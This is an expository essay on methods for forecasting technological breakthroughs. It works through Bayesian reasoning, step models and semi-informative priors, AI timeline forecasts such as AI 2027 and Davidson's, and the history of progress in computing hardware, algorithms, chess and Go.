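Comroe and Dripps brought the debate to medicine in 1976 with *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science*, another attempt to trace advances back to the research behind them. It remained influential enough for Smith (1987) to return to it in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, published in the *British Medical Journal*.

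However much credit they give to basic research, studies that work backwards from successful innovations can't show how often promising research leads to success, only that it preceded the successes they examined. Forecasters need to know that rate, and estimating it requires data on the failures as well.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the gap clear. Let *R* be a promising result and *B* a breakthrough within ten years. Then

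odds of *B* after seeing *R* = odds of *B* before × P(*R* | *B*) / P(*R* | not *B*).

Tracing backwards from a breakthrough helps estimate P(*R* | *B*), the chance that such a result appears when a breakthrough is near, but not P(*R* | not *B*), the chance that one appears when no breakthrough is coming.

Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10%, and that 90% of fields close to a breakthrough produce a result of this kind. If 80% of other fields also produce one, seeing the result raises the chance only to 11%. If just 10% of other fields do, it raises the chance to 50%. A study of successes alone would report the same 90% in both cases.

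The Hindsight report admits that the project had no control group and did not investigate failures or unused results. It argues that failure is hard to define in research, since disproving one hypothesis can be as valuable as confirming another. This is fair if the aim is to judge whether research was worth the money, but a forecaster can use a simpler definition. One could take all the results that specialists called promising in a given year and check how many had led to the expected capability 20 years later. This would also count the results that had not, which a study that starts from successes leaves out.

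### Asking researchers how far they have come

A forecaster can ask researchers how much of the whole distance their field has covered, instead of weighing individual results. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that artificial intelligence had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in the previous 20 years, at least in the areas related to probability that Hanson knew best. Hanson had noticed no acceleration, and asked other researchers with 20 years' experience the same question.

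The arithmetic is simple. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, its pace is *f*/*T* a year. The remaining distance is 1 − *f*, so at a constant pace it will take another

*T*(1 − *f*)/*f* years.

For 5% in 20 years, that is 20 × 0.95/0.05, or 380 years. For 10%, it is 180 years.

This method counts only intermediate progress and still produces a very distant date. It also depends heavily on how far a field has come toward its goal, which nobody can measure. One researcher told Hanson that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way, which implies almost 2,000 more years. Most people would struggle to say whether a field has come 1% or 5% of the way to a goal it has never reached.

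Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, uses the Human Genome Project to argue against this kind of extrapolation. In Kurzweil's telling, the project had sequenced 1% of the genome after seven years, and critics concluded that the rest would take centuries. Hanson's formula would have given 693 more years. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and 1% needs only about seven doublings to reach 100%, so the project was seven years from completion.

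If the completed fraction doubles every *D* years, the remaining time is

*D* × log₂(1/*f*).

The table applies both formulas to a field in which people have worked for 20 years, using an illustrative doubling time of five years.

| Fraction completed in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the fraction doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 22 |
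| 10% | 180 | 17 |

If progress doubles at regular intervals, a mistake about the fraction completed matters much less. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 10% is off by 17 years, compared with 1,800 years if progress continues at a constant pace. Most of the uncertainty is then about the doubling time.

The genome was an unusually good case for this method. Its length was known approximately, so 1% had a clear meaning. The work was also largely one repeated task, so a faster sequencing method could speed up much of what was left. In AI research, nobody knows the total amount of work, and the last tenth may be quite unlike the first. Kurzweil's example shows that a field at 1% can be close to finishing, but not that every such field is.

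Some researchers may reason as Kurzweil does without realising it. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers why surveys give such inconsistent answers. One possibility is that respondents expect the completed fraction to grow exponentially but do not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. They would then report slow progress so far, deny that it was speeding up, and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. Another is that the question is hopelessly difficult and the answers are meaningless.

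### How the estimates have fared

Hanson kept collecting answers informally for several years. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), most respondents thought their subfields had come less than 10% of the way to human-level ability, and simple extrapolation puts that level across subfields more than a century away. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) uses Hanson's data to estimate 372 years. But the same method gives only 32 years for a group of respondents to a larger 2016 survey, who had judged progress in machine learning as a whole or in deep learning rather than in a narrow subfield.

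At a steady pace, a forecast of 32 more years would mean the field had come more than a third of the way in 20 years. The two groups may have judged the distance differently. A researcher working on one narrow problem sees everything in it that remains unsolved, while someone considering machine learning as a whole may expect a general method to solve many such problems at once. AI Impacts similarly suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce the full range of human skills.

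The assumption of a constant pace has failed. At Hanson's rate, AI would have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human level between 2012 and 2026. The growth of METR's time horizons and the work of OpenAI's agents make it very hard to describe the change since 2012 as that small. They do not show that AI has reached human level across the board, and the date that Hanson's method implies is still centuries away.

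In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating, as did 44% of those who answered that question in Hanson's survey. A forecaster at the time could have used these answers to reject the assumption of a constant pace, but not to decide what to assume instead.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarises a later discussion in which Hanson argued that the AI boom then under way did not look different from earlier ones. He also argued that if progress is not very lumpy and nobody knows how near the goal is, there is good reason to think it is more than five years away. Someone who arrives at a random moment in a hundred-year project has only a 5% chance of arriving in its last five years. This is a sensible starting point for a forecaster with no other information, but it becomes less useful once there are measurements of how fast the field is moving. Hanson's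 comparison with earlier booms has not held up well.

### Counting the same research twice

Preparatory research can be real, relevant and easy to recognise and still deserve no extra credit in a forecast. A forecast that extrapolates a trend produced by earlier research already assumes that further research will keep producing advances.

Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, for example, predicts a 32-fold gain in a decade, or about 41% a year. Suppose a laboratory announces a new way of making chips that will allow 41% more components. The 32-fold forecast already includes ten improvements of that size, and the new method may be one of them. If so, multiplying the 32-fold gain by 1.41 to predict a 45-fold gain would count it twice.

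To avoid this, the forecaster should compare the new research with the amount that usually supports the trend. If laboratories normally have ten such improvements in development, having twelve should raise the forecast to 64-fold, and having eight should lower it to 16-fold, even though all eight are real advances. Moore reasoned similarly in 1975, when he lowered his forecast because one source of past gains was nearly exhausted.

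In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach the development of a weapon system. If the delay in chipmaking were similar, much of the basic research behind the next decade's chips would already exist. A forecaster who discovered that research could easily mistake a normal amount of it for an unusually large one.

When a record has always been zero, a forecaster can add laboratory progress to the forecast without counting it twice. For example, quantum computers have never broken an RSA-2048 key, and that record does not reflect any progress in the laboratory. Sevilla and Riedel's forecast, however, extrapolates the trend in error rates. If a better qubit design lowers the error rates of next year's machines, the trend may already allow for the improvement. A new algorithm that needs fewer qubits to break a key would lower the requirement instead of improving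 the machines, so it should be counted separately unless the forecaster had already assumed that the requirement would fall.

Expert forecasts can hide the same error. A forecaster who asks quantum physicists for a date, then moves it earlier because of a result the physicists had already read about, counts that result twice. The forecaster should adjust the date only for results that the physicists did not know about or had not expected.

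## Estimating the date of a breakthrough when several steps remain

Once forecasters have decided which preparatory results count, they still have to turn them into a date. The simplest model ignores them. It treats the breakthrough as a single jump with a constant hazard rate, so no amount of research brings it nearer until it happens. If the average wait is 20 years, the chance of a breakthrough within the next *t* years is

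1 − e^(−*t*/20).

Over a five-year period, this comes to 22%. The five-year forecast is the same on the first day of research as it is fifteen years later, whatever researchers have discovered in the meantime. Unlike Laplace's rule, the model does not lower the forecast after a failure, because it assumes that the forecaster already knows the rate.

### Four steps in sequence

Suppose instead that the breakthrough needs four steps, one after another, and that each has a constant hazard rate and takes five years on average. The average wait for the whole project is still 20 years. The number of steps that researchers complete in a given period then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting events that occur at random but at a steady average rate. If they complete μ steps on average, the chance of exactly *k* is

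e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The expected number of steps over five years, μ, is one, so the chance of completing no steps is 37%, one step 37%, two 18%, three 6%, and four or more 2%. The breakthrough arrives within five years if researchers complete at least as many steps as remain. With two steps left, for example, the chance is 26%, which is 100% minus the 37% for no steps and the 37% for one.

| Steps completed | Average wait remaining | Chance within five years | Chance in the single-jump model |
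|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 2% | 22% |
| 1 | 15 years | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 10 years | 26% | 22% |
| 3 | 5 years | 63% | 22% |

Giving credit for completed steps therefore lowers early forecasts and raises late ones. The two models agree somewhere between the first step and the second. This is why the engineer who followed quantum computing could be more pessimistic than the scorekeeper in 2020 and become more optimistic later without changing methods.

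The four-step model also gives a narrower range of dates, because slow and fast steps partly cancel out. At the start, the project has a 4% chance of taking more than 40 years, compared with 14% for the single jump. The total wait follows a gamma distribution with a shape of four, the same family that Step And Wait uses. Hanson's method of extrapolating from the fraction completed would also estimate ten more years for a project that had completed two of four equal steps in ten years, but it gives no probabilities.

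A forecaster can use part of this model without following the research. Suppose someone knows that there are four steps and that 20 years have passed without a breakthrough, but not how many steps are complete. The most likely number is three, at 45%, and averaging over all the possibilities gives a 39% chance of a breakthrough within five years. So some of the rise comes from knowing that the project has several steps and has been running for a long time. Reading the research lets the forecaster tell a project with a 63% chance from one with an 8% chance.

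### When nobody knows how many steps there are

Forecasters rarely know the number of steps in advance. Suppose researchers have completed two steps, and totals of three, four and eight are equally likely. Then one, two or six steps remain, and the chances of finishing within five years are 63%, 26% and 0.06% respectively. The average is 30%, and the one-step case contributes about 70% of it.

Uncertainty about the number of steps also changes how the forecaster should respond when researchers complete one. If they complete a third step and the breakthrough does not follow, the total cannot be three. Totals of four and eight remain equally likely, and the five-year chance becomes 32%. When the forecaster knew that there were four steps, completing the third raised the chance from 26% to 63%. If researchers then complete a fourth step without a breakthrough, the total must be eight, and the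 chance falls to 2%.

Each of the field's successes is real progress, but the fourth sharply lowers the forecast because it shows that the goal was further away than it might have been. Forecasters who give credit for each milestone should therefore decide beforehand what they will conclude if the field reaches the last milestone on their list and the capability does not appear.

### Parallel work and a hard last step

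If different groups can work on all four steps at once, the project takes as long as its slowest step. The chance of finishing any one step within five years is 63%, so the chance of finishing all four is 0.63⁴, or 16%. Once one step is done, the chance of finishing the rest within the next five years is 25%. It rises to 40% after two steps and 63% after three. The average wait for the whole project falls from 20 years to about 10.4.

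In this case, early progress is fast and then seems to stall, even though no step is harder than any other. On average, the first step takes 15 months, because any of the four can come first, but the last comes five years after the third. Someone who extrapolated from the first two or three results would expect the breakthrough too soon.

A hard step can cause the same mistake. In the earlier example, each of ten results takes twice as long as the one before. If ten groups started at the same time, one on each result, they would have nine results after 256 months and the tenth after 512. Working in parallel roughly halves the total time, but the field is only halfway through that time when it has nine results.

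The four-step forecast is just as sensitive to how long the last step takes. If that step takes 20 years on average instead of five, the five-year chance after three steps is 22% instead of 63%, the same as the single-jump model gave at the start. After two steps, it is 8% instead of 26%. Before raising the estimate much because of the steps already taken, a forecaster needs some reason to think the remaining ones are similarly difficult.

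### Semi-informative priors

When nobody can identify the steps, a forecaster may prefer a model that works without them. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) develops one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The model uses only the effort that has gone into AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

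Davidson starts from Laplace's rule. Counting each year since 1956, when the field began, as a failed trial gives 64 failures and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research, or 99% if each month counted as a trial. Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the very first attempt, instead of accepting the 50% that Laplace's rule implies. If that probability is 1/*N*, then in the version Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

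*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* equal to two, this is Laplace's rule again. Within a range from 100 to 1,000, Davidson favours an *N* of 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson bases this choice on comparisons with other achievements. In one comparison, scientific fields took a median of 75 years to reach 11 ambitious goals, although Davidson allows for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. In another, notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak.

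If the chance of success starts at 1/300 per year, 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must therefore have thought from the outset that it would take centuries, because the years of failure alone don't justify that view.

The starting point also explains most of the disagreement between the scorekeeper and the engineer in 2020. If the scorekeeper had started from 1/300 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the forecast chance of a broken key within ten years would have been 3% instead of 29%, close to the engineer's forecast of under 5%. The match is partly luck, because Davidson chose 1/300 for AGI, but it shows that the scorekeeper's high forecast came from Laplace's starting assumption and not from the years recorded as zeros.

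Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial, since a year in which research doubles should count for more than a year in which it does not grow. One version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson assumed that this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The chance by 2036 only doubles, to 8%, because more trials also mean more past failures. Another version counts each 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. That quantity was growing much faster, and the chance rises to 15%.

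Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It combined the three kinds of trial and gave an initial 10% weight to the possibility that AGI cannot be built.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, calls the framework useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning and no sensible probability. But in the version with one free parameter, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a median of 299 years, and people can discuss a median without imagining a first attempt. The commenter's doubt that the first trial has anything to do with the chances of later ones is harder to answer. Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic but argues that the choice of inputs affects the result much more.

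Davidson tested this by requiring several achievements, either in any order or in a fixed sequence, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same. This lowered the early probabilities, as in the four-step model. By 2020, however, the models had largely converged. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The extra steps have little effect because the forecaster in these models never learns how many achievements are complete, and after several decades only one might be left.

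### What happened to the 8 per cent

Davidson's framework excludes evidence of how close AI is to the goal, and Davidson acknowledges that some people would consider this the most important evidence. Such a forecast can change only if the amount of effort differs from what was expected or another year passes without success. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

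Other forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who are among the more aggressive forecasters, give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. But even METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which by design omits much of the detail in Lifland and colleagues' model, predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research about four years before Davidson's deadline. Davidson's 8% was a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing about the state of the technology, but a forecaster who used it alone in 2026 would be ignoring most of the available evidence.

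### Milestones and gaps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the first superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast names the remaining steps and estimates how long each will take, which is almost the opposite of Davidson's approach.

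The forecasters begin with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that skilled people work on for up to eight hours. They fit a logistic curve to the record scores and predict that AI will match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then list the gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. Each gap ends in a milestone that is strictly harder than the last, so AI must reach them in order. The forecasters estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplies separate estimates.

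| What AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master the specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
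| Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These figures are medians, and the ranges are wide. Lifland's 80% interval for working without tests runs from less than a month to almost four years. A computer simulation repeatedly draws one value for each gap and adds the values up. It then shortens the total, because AI that can write more of the code should speed up the research that produces better AI. The resulting median dates were late 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

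The simulation also assumes that if one gap turns out to be large, the others probably will too. In the four-step model, slow and fast steps partly cancel out because they are independent. If all four steps always took equally long, the chance at the start of a breakthrough within five years would be 22%, the same as for a single jump, instead of 2%. A forecaster who treats related gaps as independent will be too confident about the date.

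The advantage of this method over the four equal steps is that anyone can dispute a particular number. For example, Lifland and FutureSearch disagree most about work without tests, where their estimates differ by a year. But most of the numbers are judgements. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, since there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

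### Speedups and runaway trends

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) apply a similar method to the milestones after the superhuman coder. They estimate how long humans alone would need to cross each gap, with no increase in computing power. Their medians are four years to an AI that outperforms the best human researchers (unless the first superhuman coder can already do so), another 19 to one vastly better than those researchers, and another 95 to superintelligence. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years.

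Yet the forecast fits these 118 years of work into 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to speed up software progress 5-fold at the beginning and 2,000-fold at the end. If the speedup stayed at 5-fold, the work would take more than 23 years. The date therefore depends at least as much on the speedups as on the gaps, and in 2025 nobody could measure speedups of that size.

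An error in the timelines code shows how much even modest speedups matter. If AI sped up progress 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, the speedup halfway should have been about 1.9-fold, but the code calculated about 3.1-fold. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that the error had moved the median by about nine months.

Another assumption concerns the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the simpler of their two models, which just extends METR's time horizons, the typical first doubling takes 4.5 months. The doubling times then form a series:

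4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

An infinite number of doublings fits into those 45 months, so AI would pass any threshold the forecasters chose by the end of 2028, whether a month of work or a million years. In such a model, disagreement about the goal's difficulty has little effect on the latest possible date. Lifland's update of May 2025 lowered the initial chance of this kind of growth and let that chance rise as tasks get longer.

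### Five forecasts in nineteen months

Lifland and colleagues have revised their forecasts repeatedly, so readers can see what changed them. The milestones in the table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, and is slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, and is harder to achieve.

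| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2030 | Diminishing returns to software research |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | A new model with smaller speedups before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
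| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The first two dates are the model's unadjusted outputs. Lifland's own forecast in April 2025 was already 2030, to allow for errors that nobody had found yet.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original models in December and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that change. Kokotajlo was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder must handle from three years to one. This revision changed the threshold, not the measured trend.

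Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of this approach assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is currently 2, that the doubling time is five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The threshold is clearer for uplift than for time horizons, but the measurements of uplift are poor because they rely heavily on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

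The largest revision came in November. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI's own contribution to the faster progress was a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

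Publishing a model that can prove so wrong is good practice, because readers can see which assumption failed. But the November forecast depends heavily on one company's data and on an estimate with a wide plausible range. Keeping only the simulations that match a single central estimate will make them look more certain than they should.

### Objections to the gap method

Complexity is one concern. METR's research note counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in METR's own simpler model. Changing a single parameter, which determines whether doublings get easier or harder, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Published ranges can include that uncertainty, but a reader who remembers only the median will miss it.

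*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's slower forecast, points out that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model. All the forecasters therefore adjusted their final answers for factors the model left out. These adjustments are sensible, but they bring back some of the unexplained judgement the list of gaps was meant to replace.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that the method has a poor record because people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, and keep finding new gaps after AI crosses the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, though people did once think chess would require general intelligence. Project Hindsight found the same problem among weapons engineers, who underestimated how much research their projects still needed.

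Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps that the list had missed, about an eighth of the total. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months, or a fifth. A single new gap as large as Lifland's estimate for working without tests would use up Lifland's allowance. A forecast should also account from the start for the possibility of a much longer list. In the example with three, four or eight steps, including the possibility of eight lowered the five-year forecast from 45% to 30% after two steps, and from 63% to 32% after three.

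## Jumps and steady gains in computer hardware and algorithms

How quickly researchers close gaps like these depends partly on how fast computers and algorithms improve. Computing has become cheaper rapidly and fairly steadily since the 1940s, even though engineers have replaced the technology inside computers several times. Algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow, have improved much less evenly.

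### Two centuries of hardware

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 computing devices with a clerk working by hand. On its index, someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a computing power of one. A 2006 computer scored about two trillion. The index links different tests, from addition speed for early calculators to modern benchmarks, so errors could build up across the links. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a modern PC on simple sums. It was 470 billion times as fast as the clerk, close to the index's figure of 410 billion for the same machine.

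Progress was slow until the Second World War. The typical device of 1900–39 was only about 18 times as powerful as the clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. ENIAC, the first automatic electronic computer, appeared the same year.

The table converts Nordhaus's growth rates into ordinary percentages and sets them beside the main changes in technology.

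| Period | Average yearly fall in the cost of computing | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators, then relays |
| 1945–55 | 36% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 35% | Transistors |
| 1965–75 | 30% | Integrated circuits, then the microprocessor (1971) |
| 1975–85 | 19% | None |
| 1985–95 | 52% | None |
| After 1995 | 46% | None |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 were clearly larger than chance would explain. The first came with electronic computers, but the second came while the industry was still using microprocessors descended from Intel's first, in machines with the same basic design as those of the 1940s. Even the switch from tubes to transistors barely changed the rate of improvement. Tube computers stayed in Nordhaus's data until 1961, five years after the first transistor machines, so transistors probably began close to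 the level of tubes.

Nordhaus's method tests for changes in the rate of progress at ten-year intervals, so it could miss a technology that raised performance once without changing that rate. The 1940s may have brought a jump of this kind as well as a faster rate. The typical device of that decade had 94 times the computing power of its predecessors, a gain that would have taken about 190 years at the earlier rate. But this figure compares groups of machines, so it cannot show whether the gain came from one machine or from several smaller improvements in quick succession. The new machines were also expensive, so the cost of a given amount of computing fell less than fourfold.

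The choice of metric also matters for later decades. The typical computer of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as one from the 1970s, probably because the later group includes many small personal computers, but each unit of computing power cost about one-twelfth as much. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record and finds that the cost of computation is still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

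### How often algorithms improve

A better algorithm can speed up a computation on the same machine. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms in its family.

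By that standard, a family averaged only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. But a single improvement could be enormous. One family of algorithms arranges data in a tree that a computer can search quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time, so each extra item multiplies the work. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to *n*³ steps for *n* items, and that same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about *n* log *n*. Nobody has since found an exact method with a better growth rate.

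The value of an algorithmic improvement depends on the size of the problem. Finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, known as the maximum subarray problem, once took *n*³ steps for a list of *n* items and now takes *n*. The number of steps falls by a factor of a million for a thousand items and a trillion for a million items. Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares the trillion-fold gain with a 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years.

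| Problem size | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

These yearly rates average one or two jumps over several decades, so progress in almost every year differs from them. A hazard rate, the chance of a jump in a given year, would be more useful to a forecaster. For example, Sherry and Thompson estimate that an algorithm taking *n*² steps had a 0.5% chance per year of being replaced by one taking *n* steps, or about 5% over a decade.

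An average hazard rate can also mislead, because progress was uneven across algorithm families. Just under half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential method with a much faster one. If improvements had come at random and at the same rate in every family, only about 24% of families would have had none. Some of the stagnant families already had the best possible algorithm, so before expecting another step, a forecaster should check whether anyone has proved that no faster algorithm exists.

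Sherry and Thompson excluded approximate methods and gains that leave the growth rate unchanged, though these can matter more to users. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes more than two minutes with a simple Python program and about 40 milliseconds with NumPy, a standard library. NumPy is more than 3,000 times faster, but its usual method still takes about *n*³ steps, so the speedup would not count as an improvement in their survey.

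### One invention, many years of progress

Many AI forecasts assume that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to train a model. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with and without particular changes, extrapolated the results to the 2023 level of computation estimated from the trend among notable models, and used earlier research to fill some gaps. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain.

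| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

LSTMs are an older type of neural network that processes text one token at a time. Transformers, introduced in 2017, use attention to compare many tokens at once. Their advantage over LSTMs grows with the amount of computation. In experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

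Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, which compounds to a 130-fold gain over a decade, even if nobody invents anything after the transformer. Relative to other transformers, efficiency would not improve. The smooth gain over LSTMs would come from steady growth in spending on computers and a single invention, so it would not be evidence that researchers were producing new ideas at a steady rate.

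The share credited to transformers is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far magnifies small errors in the measured trend. The total also falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in this stage of training comes mostly from better data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and instead took a roughly threefold gain from earlier studies. In a revised version of their paper, they cite Patel and Han and accept that newer datasets could have a larger effect. If data turns out to explain much of the progress, transformers' share will be lower than 72%.

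Important inventions are also hard to recognise when their gains depend on scale, since an idea that looks modest on a small computer may be worth far more on a large one. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests a related reason why hardware and algorithms often improve at similar rates: there may be plenty of good ideas for algorithms that researchers cannot explore until they have better hardware.

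### Chess

Chess shows how a steadily improving technology can produce a single famous date. Elo ratings measure a player's strength from results against other rated players. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The best chess programs of the late 1960s were rated roughly 1,500, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800 in 1997. Programs closed this gap at an average of about 43 points a year, and AI Impacts found no jump in their ratings equal to ten or more years of progress. Measured by whether a computer had beaten the world champion in a match, however, progress came in a single step in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

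Suppose for simplicity that a match has six games with no draws, and that winning it takes four. A program rated 400 points below the champion would have about a 0.1% chance of winning, compared with 3% at 200 points below, 34% with equal ratings and 85% at 200 points above. If programs gain 43 points a year, the chance takes about nine years to rise from 3% to 85%. Forecasters could therefore use the rating trend to predict roughly the right decade, but the exact year depended on luck and on when somebody arranged a match.

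In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when there was almost no record of chess programs to extrapolate from. In 1990 Kurzweil used the trend in the programs' ratings to predict that it would happen by 2000.

### Go

Go is harder for computers than chess because it has far more possible moves. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional who had given it a handicap of nine stones. By 2012 the program Zen could win with a handicap of four. A straight line through those two results would reach an even game in early 2015. But in 2013 and 2014 the leading program Crazy Stone was still playing professionals with a four-stone handicap. Its creator, Rémi Coulom, guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years.

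DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Its win over Lee came about eight years earlier than Coulom's estimate but roughly a year later than expected from the 2008–2012 trend. Both trends rest on a few exhibition games against different professionals, so the size of the jump in years is very uncertain.

The ratings in DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo also allow a rough correction for hardware. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and AlphaGo 3,140, a gap of 1,211 points. That version of AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics chips. On one computer with eight chips it was rated 2,890, and with a single chip 2,181. Hardware therefore explains between a fifth and four-fifths of the gap, depending on how much hardware one considers normal for a Go program. Even if it explains four-fifths, the remaining gain of about 250 points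 would give AlphaGo an expected score of 81% against Crazy Stone.

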